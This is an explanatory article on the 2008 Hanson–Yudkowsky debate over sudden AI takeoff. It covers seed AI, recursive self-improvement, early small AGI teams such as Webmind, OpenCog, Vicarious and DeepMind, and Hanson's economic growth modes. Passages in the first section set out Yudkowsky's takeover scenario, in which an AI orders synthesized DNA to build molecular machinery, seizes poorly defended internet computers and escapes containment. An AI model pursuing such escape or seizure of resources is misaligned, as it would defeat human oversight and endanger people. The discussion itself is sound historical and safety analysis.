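# The "brain in a box in a basement" and the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden AI takeoff

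## What was the "brain in a box in a basement", and what was the 2008 debate about?

The "brain in a box in a basement" is a scenario for how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of the mental work people can, might first arrive. A small group of programmers, working mostly out of sight, writes a program that can improve its own design. The program gets better at improving itself until it is far more capable than its makers, and soon afterwards more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how likely this was in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought it was a serious possibility that people should prepare for. Hanson thought it was very unlikely and expected the gains from machine intelligence to spread through an economy of competitors and trading partners.

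The phrase came later than the posts. Yudkowsky used it on 29 June 2011, when he and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the transcript, in which he credits the phrase to someone he does not name: "I love that phrase, so I stole it."

The team he had in mind resembled the small AGI projects of the day. It finds some new and deep insights into how intelligence works, combines them with other scientists' published work, and starts building in its basement. After a while it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Later in the debate Yudkowsky extended the scenario. The AI reads the internet and very quickly absorbs much of what people have stored there. It works out how proteins fold, emails a DNA sequence to a firm that makes proteins to order, and receives the product by courier in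 72 hours, so it can start building molecular machinery. The AI also wouldn't have to stay on its first computer. Yudkowsky had pointed out in a 2008 comment that an AI could seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

Hanson told the Jane Street audience that this story requires a great deal of the box, which has to outcompete everyone else on Earth throughout its rise. He compared the box to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on an island with a few companions, and said that such things make wonderful fiction.

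### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to seed AI

The idea of runaway self-improvement is much older than the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. The statistician I. J. Good gave its best-known statement in 1965, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes to introduce the subject. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

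Good's argument establishes that machines would keep getting better, but gives little indication of how fast. It doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long each would take to design. If each improvement were harder to make than the last, the explosion could slow drastically. Most of the later debate is about the pace of improvement.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann held that automata below a certain complexity can only build automata simpler than themselves, while above that threshold the process can become "explosive". Good had already written of an "explosion" in 1959. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, later quoted Good's 1965 argument and introduced it to the writers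 who took up the word "singularity".

The idea of an intelligence explosion didn't require a small team, and some early writers seem to have accepted the explosion while rejecting the idea that a small team could start it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". In a passage on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* page, he reasons that it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts computing at once. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build it before 2000. Cade, another writer in Muehlhauser's timeline, argued in 1966 that a machine of this kind would take a major national effort.

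Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into something closer to an engineering plan. In *Re: AI*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (the general design of its mind). The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

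Good's explosion starts from a machine that already surpasses everybody, whereas Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) describes a seed AI as "initially dumber than human". The programmers have to build only the seed, and the program does the rest itself. If this is true, people would have to build much less to start an intelligence explosion.

Even so, Yudkowsky did not at first believe that one small group could build a true mind. In the same document, which he kept revising into 2001, he said the task was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He planned to publish the core design as open-source software and let a commercial industry grow up around it, much as the web had grown, with 2010 as the target date and 2005 as the preferred one. After the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, was founded in July 2000, he added a note at the top saying that a private research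 team would now design the seed AI. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of the problem, which might make it possible to succeed with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the industry plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved less tractable than expected. The small-team plan thus depended on his estimate of how hard the job was, which he had already revised once within a couple of years.

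The scenario was complete by June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that would be good for people, took as its "default" a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then reaches advanced technology as fast as the physical world allows. He worked from this scenario because he thought it was the most likely outcome, and because he thought a designer of safe AI should plan for the hardest case, as a bridge engineer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. His glossary defines a "hard takeoff" as a passage from human level or below to superintelligence within days or hours.

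"Foom" became the debate's word for a hard takeoff. It is not an acronym, according to an editor on a discussion page preserved by GreaterWrong. The two men had in mind jumps lasting anywhere from hours to weeks. A takeoff could also be local or global. In a local takeoff, one project or machine outgrows the rest of the world combined. In a global takeoff, many developers and the wider economy speed up together, sharing and trading their advances.

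### Who debated, and when

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy, had spent nine years as a computer researcher, and was an early advocate of prediction markets. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and worked there on what he called Friendly AI. In 2008 both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

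Their first exchange was in June 2008. Hanson had published posts that treated the next great technical change as another jump in the world economy's growth rate, like those that came with farming and industry. On 23 June Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong graph to draw, because a self-improving AI would change the process that produces improvements. He presented the post as a partial answer, with a fuller one to follow. Hanson responded the same day that his analysis rested on ideas social scientists had long tested, while Yudkowsky's rested on a new, untested theory.

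The main series ran through November and December 2008 and came to more than fifty posts. Hanson opened it on 12 November with a parable about an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. The company plans to keep improving the tools, and to keep the results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. A few days later he asked why, if nobody should believe UberTool, the same story would be reasonable when the tool is a mind. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the order of animal brains or human brains, and that farming, which Hanson counted among the great jumps, set too low a standard.

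Guests Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed. Shulman wrote two posts about whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original would, and Miller wrote one titled "Billion Dollar Bots".

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the future world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Two years later, MIRI published the e-book, which contains the posts, the Jane Street transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström (2013) gives its length as 730 pages. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book but declined to say who was right.

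### Yudkowsky's case, as Hanson summarised it

The most compact versions of Yudkowsky's argument come from his opponent. On 18 November 2008 Hanson asked him to lay out the analysis behind his view, and when no answer came Hanson wrote one for him, in a post called "AI Go Foom". It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware. People understand their own brains too poorly for that, and change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts.
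2. A mind with no fixed ceiling that concentrates on improving itself can probably go on doing so indefinitely, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter.
3. The speed also depends on how many of its parts it can usefully change. All else equal, then, a machine's intelligence grows faster than a human brain's.
4. Whatever its handicap at the start, the faster grower wins in the end. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, one computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

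The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. The first three steps compare a machine with a single human brain, but in the fourth the machine beats the whole world, which means several billion brains along with their tools, institutions and existing machines. To do that, the AI must outgrow civilisation, and it is not obvious that being able to edit its own code is enough.

Yudkowsky did not adopt the summary, and in a reply that he admitted was rushed, he emphasized feedback. He argued that natural selection, and later human brains, had stayed almost fixed while the things they produced got better. An AI would use its output to improve itself, and he expected the resulting curve to be either flat or, above some threshold, a foom.

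Hanson tried again on 30 November, in "Stuck In Throat". In this telling, a human-level AI will probably appear within a few decades, when a stupid AI makes itself smarter. The process is slow and quiet at first, and the world can easily overlook it. Then the AI goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, because it can change its basic architecture and people cannot. Existing architectures are so bad that an AI starting from one would take an eternity, so success has to come from hard, mathematical thinking that yields much better ones. Nobody can contain the resulting AI or infer its aims from how it behaved when it was weak. If one cannot stop everyone else from trying, the only reasonable course is to be first, with an AI whose goals one really knows.

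Hanson accepted that last step as a conditional, but he found the speed implausible. He objected that a doubling time of an hour, for example, was far out of line with earlier growth rates and with what most AI researchers he had talked to believed. The timescale mattered to him because rival teams could not react nearly that fast. He also doubted that people would soon find architectures that made so much difference, and that a single quantity called "smarts" could describe what many different AIs can do. He suggested that the AI's creators could perhaps slow it down near the human level and see what it wanted.

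The number of days was never firm. Hanson put it at "a few days" in one summary, under a week in the next and a weekend in a third, from 2013, while Yudkowsky's own texts range from hours to weeks. The difference matters little, because any of these periods would be too short for a competitor to copy the leader's work.

### What they agreed on

Hanson and Yudkowsky both took the prospect of machine intelligence seriously. In "Setting the Stage", his post of 18 November, Hanson listed the points on which he thought they agreed: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not appear within a century; past trends suggest the future only weakly; and some people should already be working out how to make such machines friendly. The two differed modestly over the most likely route, with Hanson betting on brain emulation and Yudkowsky on AI that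 people write by hand.

Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea but did not address the numbers. Both estimates are high enough to justify some work on a danger of this size. Hanson accepted this, saying at Jane Street that somebody ought to be working on the possibility and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

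Hanson thought it quite likely that thinking machines would make the world economy grow much faster than before, with everyone sharing and exchanging what they had. Yudkowsky wanted to separate two questions: whether a program could exist that learns and invents vastly faster than people do, and whether one group would have it to itself. The answers are connected, because a faster takeoff makes it harder for anybody to catch up, unless the leader's methods leak or the leader needs things that only others can supply. A month's lead amounts to thirty doublings if ability doubles every day, but less than a tenth of a doubling if it doubles every year.

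Hanson and Yudkowsky reached their numbers by different methods. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had used on many past cases. Yudkowsky thought that past patterns become unreliable guides when their causes change, and preferred to reason about the causes. Häggström describes this as induction against deduction. Their disagreement embarrassed them a little, since both knew Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing.

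### Why a small team seemed a natural candidate

AI projects in 2008 had no common product to build on. They mostly wrote their own code from scratch and made little use of the knowledge in other projects' code. Yudkowsky compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other, so a group working alone gave up much less than a country that cut itself off from world trade. Computing power did not look like the obstacle either. Hanson remarked at Jane Street that lots of people had machines in their basements as good as the hero's, and Yudkowsky spoke of what the right program might do on a large computing cluster of the time. The older AI researchers Hanson knew thought success was many decades off. Both men pictured AI, if it came by programming, as hand-written code built on a few big insights and many little ones, and neither listed training an enormous neural network on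 text as a route. If the main thing missing was ideas, a handful of clever people might find them as readily as a large company could. One researcher, Douglas Lenat, had written Eurisko in the 1980s, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

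## Which small teams were trying to build general AI, and what became of them?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, small teams had been trying to write a general AI for about a decade. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry, lists the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI among the organisations pursuing seed AI, and says that nobody is known to have built one. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview of the field, the AI researcher Pei Wang dates renewed calls for general-purpose systems to roughly 2004–2007. Before that, most AI researchers had settled into narrower specialities.

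### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose the institute gave the US tax authorities: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders wanted to build this AI as fast as possible. MIRI (2024) later explained that they had assumed a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral.

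In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once the institute had a major sponsor. He thought that might be too few to finish by 2010, but would probably be enough given unlimited time.

The institute's one real software project was a programming language called Flare, which it launched in July 2001. Flare programs and their data would be written in XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. A programmer can add a new label to an XML element without breaking the code that reads the old ones. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped that this would make programs easier to adapt, and would let an AI examine and alter its own source code without its makers having to become compiler experts. Dmitriy Myshkin led the team of five, with Yudkowsky in charge of specifications. They hoped to start coding in late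 August. The institute cancelled the project in 2003.

Flare was only a tool, and the AI itself was further off. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), a message to a mailing list, lists getting the parts of the mind to work separately as the first goal. The next is to have them jointly produce a single "choreographed" thought, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. The institute never announced that it had reached either goal. *SIAI*, a review of the institute's tax filings, finds that its grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for work on AI.

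In late 2002 Yudkowsky decided to stop, as he recounted six years later in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post from shortly before the debate with Hanson. He had looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and concluded that, if anyone had managed to build them, they would have killed him and everybody else. He thought the right thing to say was "I'm not ready to write code", which he called a terribly difficult admission in a field where people judged one another by their programs. He hadn't given up on building an AI. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

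Shane Legg, the machine-learning researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, appears to have written one of the comments under the 2008 post. The commenter objected to Yudkowsky's plan to solve the safety problem first and build a powerful AGI afterwards. He thought that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first AGI, so anyone who followed this plan would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to study. Yudkowsky had already answered the argument about rivals in his post, where he said that being ahead of other projects doesn't help if your own AI kills you.

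The institute's official purpose changed slowly. In 2007 it became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and foster a research community around it. In 2013, when the institute renamed itself MIRI, its stated purpose still included the option of building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". In practice, the staff were doing other work by then. They ran the annual Singularity Summit, built a community interested in rationality and, from 2013, did mathematics, including work on how a program that rewrites itself could justifiably trust its successor. MIRI began a more engineering-heavy research push in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had judged that push a failure.

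The institute had little money when the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed it in February 2011. It was spending about $500,000 a year, and Yudkowsky's salary was $80,000. GiveWell (2011) recorded that staff saw some of their outreach as groundwork for a Friendly AI team "in the future". By 2025 the budget had grown to roughly $7.1 million, but it now funds a campaign against building superintelligence. MIRI (2025) describes a communications team of about seven, a governance team that works on treaties, and a small amount of technical alignment research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the governance team's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. In October 2026 MIRI was still updating a memo on China's willingness to help govern AI.

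### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel got much further with his code. He had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science before he and five co-founders obtained a few months' seed money in early 1998 from the family of co-founder Lisa Pazer. Their company, first called Intelligenesis and later Webmind Inc., set out to build and sell the world's first truly intelligent program. Goertzel hoped that a program able to read the internet and write back to it would turn the network into a "global brain".

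He told the story a week after the company closed, in a frank essay, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001). Webmind's design came from a theory he called the psynet model, which treats a mind as a large population of small software agents. Each agent acts partly on its own, recognises patterns in the others and can create new agents. Webmind's engineers grouped the agents into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. Agents resembling a neural network found loose associations, which guided the reasoning. A process modelled on natural selection proposed new concepts, which the reasoning module then evaluated.

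In 1999 the team thought it would soon achieve real intelligence. Then the code began to fail because it had become too complex, and programmers in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, rewrote the core from scratch. At one point the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. By late 2000 Goertzel again thought they were close. He wrote that he could go through any psychology textbook and explain how the design covered each aspect of the mind in it.

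At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to have every module working together across many machines. It ran hundreds of times too slowly to begin teaching it. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and the engineers could not find good values for them because each experiment took too long. The whole system had more than 750,000 lines of Java. One of the Brazilians had just rewritten the most critical parts in about 5,000 lines of C, a fast language, when the team ran out of money.

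Webmind had funded itself with venture capital, loans from friends and income from a few products, including a program that analyzed news to predict financial markets. After the internet bubble burst, an overseas media company withdrew a promised investment after eight months of negotiation. Part of another funding round then fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. According to the company, its AI Engine had been due to be finished in mid-2002.

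Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and a slow start in selling services to customers. He thought five years of guaranteed funding would have suited the work much better. He did not think the design was at fault, and his estimates barely changed. Within months, his Real AI Institute was asking for $500,000 to pay a core team, which it believed could launch a "baby digital mind" by the end of March 2002. Donors had no good way to check whether this estimate was realistic, because Goertzel measured progress by how complete the design was, and a program built from a complete design can still do nothing clever.

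Goertzel and several colleagues started again in 2001 with a smaller company, Novamente, which did contract work to support its research. He also became director of research at the Singularity Institute in 2007. The next year Novamente donated its code and designs, the institute gave a grant, and together they started OpenCog, an open-source project. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns. Like Webmind, OpenCog was based on the idea that intelligence comes from many different methods working together. Its programs for logical inference, evolutionary learning and directing attention all read from and write to one shared network of knowledge.

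According to Timelines, Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, after the executive director who had worked with him left and the institute lost interest in OpenCog. The Milken Institute's profile *Ben Goertzel* describes him as chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and head of SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI programs. SingularityNET raised about $36 million in December 2017 by selling digital tokens, and it has backed a full rewrite of OpenCog called Hyperon. The work that began with Webmind is nearly thirty years old and has attracted money in three quite different markets, but it has not produced a general AI.

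### Adaptive AI, Numenta and Vicarious

Peter Voss had built and sold business software in South Africa before he founded Adaptive AI in the Los Angeles area in 2001. He thought a general intelligence needed a fairly short list of core abilities, above all learning new concepts continually from experience and relating them to its existing knowledge. His team of about a dozen people planned to build those abilities into one compact system and let it learn the rest.

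After several years of research Voss needed income, so in 2008 he launched SmartAction, which automated phone calls for businesses. He later left to return to general AI, and his current company, Aigo, sells conversational assistants that combine a learned network of concepts with explicit reasoning. Voss argues that large language models are the wrong route because they cannot keep learning cheaply after training. He may be right about that weakness, but Aigo's assistants can do a far narrower range of things than those models.

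Jeff Hawkins, who had made his name and his money with the PalmPilot handheld computer, based his approach to AI on the brain. In 2005 he founded Numenta in California with Donna Dubinsky, his business partner from Palm, and Dileep George, a young engineer. Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, uses much the same learning procedure everywhere, for sight, sound and language alike. If so, a team that worked out this procedure could put it into software. Numenta's version, hierarchical temporal memory, learns sequences and constantly predicts what will come next. The company used it to spot odd patterns in streams of data, such as readings from computer servers.

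Hawkins wanted machine intelligence but did not expect a sudden takeoff. He has argued that a machine would have to gather its knowledge from the world, and that much of this learning takes time however fast the machine thinks. Numenta published its theories and in 2013 released its code for anyone to use. In the early 2020s it sold software that made other people's neural networks run more cheaply. In 2024 the Thousand Brains Project, now a separate nonprofit, took over its brain research. Numenta has survived for two decades and contributed ideas to neuroscience, but its method never became competitive with mainstream neural networks on the tasks most researchers care about.

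George left Numenta and in 2010 founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. It was the best-funded of the brain-inspired companies, raising $15 million in 2012 and another $40 million in 2014, from investors who included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Phoenix wanted to build a computer that thinks like a person by reproducing the function of the neocortex in software. In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its program could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from machines. It did not publish the method until 2017, in a paper in *Science*. The program recognised letters by building them from contours and surfaces, and needed far fewer examples than a standard neural network.

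That result was real and efficient, but it did not lead to general intelligence, and Vicarious turned to robots for warehouses and factories. In 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought the company for about $100 million. Most of the business went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, while George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind.

### The Gödel machine, a design on paper

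In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a university researcher working without a company at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave one of the clearest descriptions of a seed AI. It was a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine has two parts running side by side. One acts in the world and collects reward. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own complete code, what is known of its environment, and the reward it is meant to maximise. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this inequality:

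expected future reward if the machine switches to the new code now > expected future reward if it keeps the old code and goes on searching

Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch, which may replace any part of the machine, including the searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the machine might find by waiting, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting is not worth it. In this sense Schmidhuber could call each switch globally optimal, given the axioms.

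A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. This gives a strong guarantee, but it rules out any useful change that the machine can't prove useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a rich enough formal system always leaves some truths unprovable. Even where a proof exists, finding it could take longer than the machine will last. The axioms would also have to describe the environment well enough to support proofs about future reward, which nobody can do for the ordinary world. Schmidhuber and a colleague later sketched how to implement a Gödel machine, but no one has built one that made a substantial improvement to itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system named after it, tests each change by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

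It is useful as a definition, though, because it shows that the idea of a program improving all of itself, including the part that does the improving, is coherent. The theorem doesn't address how fast such a program would make progress.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him for a book title. He then took his doctorate at IDSIA with a thesis on machine superintelligence, for which the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize. At University College London he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and had run a video-game company. In September 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked in charities and public policy.

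Hassabis and Legg found their first large investor through the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had been matching donations to the institute since the winter of 2005–2006 and sat on its board of advisors. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house, and Hassabis, who knew that Thiel played chess, opened with a question about bishops and knights. Thiel's fund invested about £1.4 million in their company. He had also invested in Vicarious, so he was backing three of the projects described here.

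DeepMind's later investors included Elon Musk, Scott Banister, Horizons Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, according to LittleSis, a database of business and political connections. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn, a developer of Skype who also donated to MIRI, corrected an account of his role. He said his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

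DeepMind's founders told investors plainly that they meant to build AGI, at a time when saying so could make a researcher look like a crank. They told the public very little, and for its first few years the company had an almost empty website and no significant product.

DeepMind planned to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. Video games suited this well because they supply a score automatically and a computer can play them around the clock. In December 2013 DeepMind published a program that learned seven Atari games from the screen's pixels, using the same design and settings for each. It beat earlier learning programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. The program did not rewrite its own source code, and only the network changed as it learned, using a method its designers had fixed.

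Google bought DeepMind a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind*, an article on the company's history, dates the deal to 27 January 2014 and puts the price at £400 million, though other reports gave higher figures. DeepMind then had fewer than a hundred employees. Hassabis has given much the same reasons for the sale ever since. Raising money took time he wanted for research, investors would eventually have wanted products, and Google had far more computing power than DeepMind could buy. He preferred trying to solve intelligence to trying to build a big business. The founders asked for conditions, including an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology.

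In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined Google DeepMind has thousands of staff and builds Google's Gemini models. DeepMind was the only small team in this circle to become one of the world's leading AI developers, and it did so after it had stopped being independent.

### How secretive were they?

Most of these teams sought attention, whereas the scenario involves a team that outsiders overlook. Webmind relied on publicity, and a column in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in many private investors and kept the company going for about half a year. In the trade press, Rogers at Tech Monitor described the company's claim that its software would help turn the internet into a collective mind. The Singularity Institute published its strategy, its designs and even its second thoughts. OpenCog and, later, Numenta gave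 their code away, and Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine as an ordinary scientific paper.

The teams that kept their work private matter more for the scenario. The Singularity Institute developed Flare in the open, but in July 2001 Yudkowsky described the AI itself as a closed-source project in which outside volunteers might write isolated pieces. He gave the practical reason that everyone working on the core would need a deep understanding of the whole, so the work could not be divided among strangers. Voss also kept his code private. Vicarious withheld its CAPTCHA method for four years, and DeepMind disclosed the least of all.

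Even DeepMind, however, had to explain itself to investors and recruits, who told other people about it. A poor team can hide its code much more easily than its existence because it needs other people's money, while a rich company has less need to tell outsiders what it is doing. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), Goertzel doubted that Google had a secret AGI project, although people kept telling him it must. He had visited the company and talked to its director of research, Peter Norvig. He could still see why people suspected such a project, given Google's money, its computers and all the AI researchers it had hired.

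### Why did DeepMind get further?

Early funding explains little about what became of these teams. Webmind hired 130 people during the dot-com boom, when investors funded technology companies generously, and Vicarious raised tens of millions of dollars. DeepMind's first funding round was modest by comparison.

Computing power explains more, but the case of Webmind suggests that slow machines were not the main thing holding it back. If a program is 300 times too slow, and computers double in speed every 18 months, they will be fast enough in about twelve years. Goertzel's successor projects had more than twelve years, though the comparison isn't exact because they changed the design a good deal.

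Measurable results helped DeepMind in at least two ways. Its researchers could use a game score to check each day whether a change had worked, and an outsider such as Google could judge the company without having to accept a theory of mind. Webmind had no equivalent for its main project. Yet Vicarious also had a measurable success, and Numenta tested its software on real data, so measurable results can't fully explain the difference either.

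The remaining difference is the method, which I would rank first when comparing DeepMind with Vicarious. Vicarious designed its program to do well with few examples. DeepMind's neural networks needed large amounts of data and computation, which looked like a defect in 2010 but meant that they kept improving as both became cheaper. DeepMind could also hire from the hundreds of researchers elsewhere who were working on neural networks, and use what they published. OpenCog, Numenta and Aigo each had their own design and had to make most of the improvements themselves.

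These judgments rely on hindsight. In 2010, neural networks were only one of several plausible approaches, and one success among half a dozen projects is weak evidence for any rule about what works.

The failures are also limited evidence, since they show only that these particular designs, with the people and money behind them, did not produce general intelligence. Someone with a better idea might still have succeeded, just as many failed flying machines did not prove flight impossible. The failures are stronger evidence that the people involved were overconfident. Yudkowsky had aimed for 2010 at the latest and Webmind for 2002, and both had badly underestimated the job.

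None of these teams had a program capable of recursive self-improvement, so none could test the most disputed part of the scenario, which is whether that process speeds up or stalls. Yudkowsky could explain each failure by saying that the team had not yet found the key insight. Hanson instead drew on the history of economic growth to explain why small teams with clever tools kept falling short.

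## Why did Hanson expect the whole economy to speed up instead?

Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expected a sudden acceleration, but he expected it in the whole world economy rather than in a single AI. He had developed the idea ten years before the debate, in a paper that divides the past two million years into a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. The economy rarely switched modes, and each switch made growth more than a hundred times faster. If another switch resembled the earlier ones, world output would double every couple of weeks.

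### The arithmetic of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, started from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, going back to one million BC. Nobody kept accounts for most of that time, so De Long relied on population estimates and the fact that people long consumed about the same amount each. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which came from a single author writing in 1960, with newer estimates based partly on genetics. His final series had 54 data points.

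Hanson's June 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a simple version of the calculation. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took about 230,000 years. Output doubled about every 900 years once people farmed, and came to double about every 15 years in the industrial era.

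Hanson fitted a curve to the whole series, joining each old mode to the new one with a formula that economists use for combining inputs. If the old mode alone would produce x and the new one y, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). With a = 1, the two outputs add. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson took this to mean that farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land, while farming and industry helped each other.

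| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

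The industrial doubling time looks too short because it describes the new growth mode alone. When Hanson wrote, the world was still partway through a slow transition to it, and actual output was doubling about every 15 years.

To get the next mode, he assumed that its speed-up would match one of the earlier ones:

- 6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks
- 6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 0.026 years, or 1.3 weeks

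The jump from brain growth to hunting gives a figure in between. Hanson used a similar method to estimate when the next mode would begin. Industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that measure the next mode was overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the switch would come around 2072.

He also tentatively explained why the economy had not grown faster from the start. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. It could then grow at its own faster rate for a long time before it was large enough to affect the total.

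### How firm is "weeks"?

The forecast rests on two jumps between human economies, or three if we count the jump from brain growth, which was not growth in output. These are too few cases to tell how much the speed-ups normally vary.

The forecast depends just as much on the choice of formula. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which needs an extra mode between farming and industry, doubling every 58 years. Its average error is 1.8%, against 1.7% for the version he preferred, so the two fit the data about equally well. But the extra mode splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, and the predicted next doubling time then ranges from 0.05 years (less than three weeks) to four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years when he first announced the idea to a mailing list. No economy has ever doubled in two weeks, but doubling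 in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which several countries have come close to for short periods.

The figures in the IEEE Spectrum article don't quite fit together either. Hanson wrote there that growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold, and that an economy now doubling every 15 years would then double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter times seem to come from the paper's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy had not reached.

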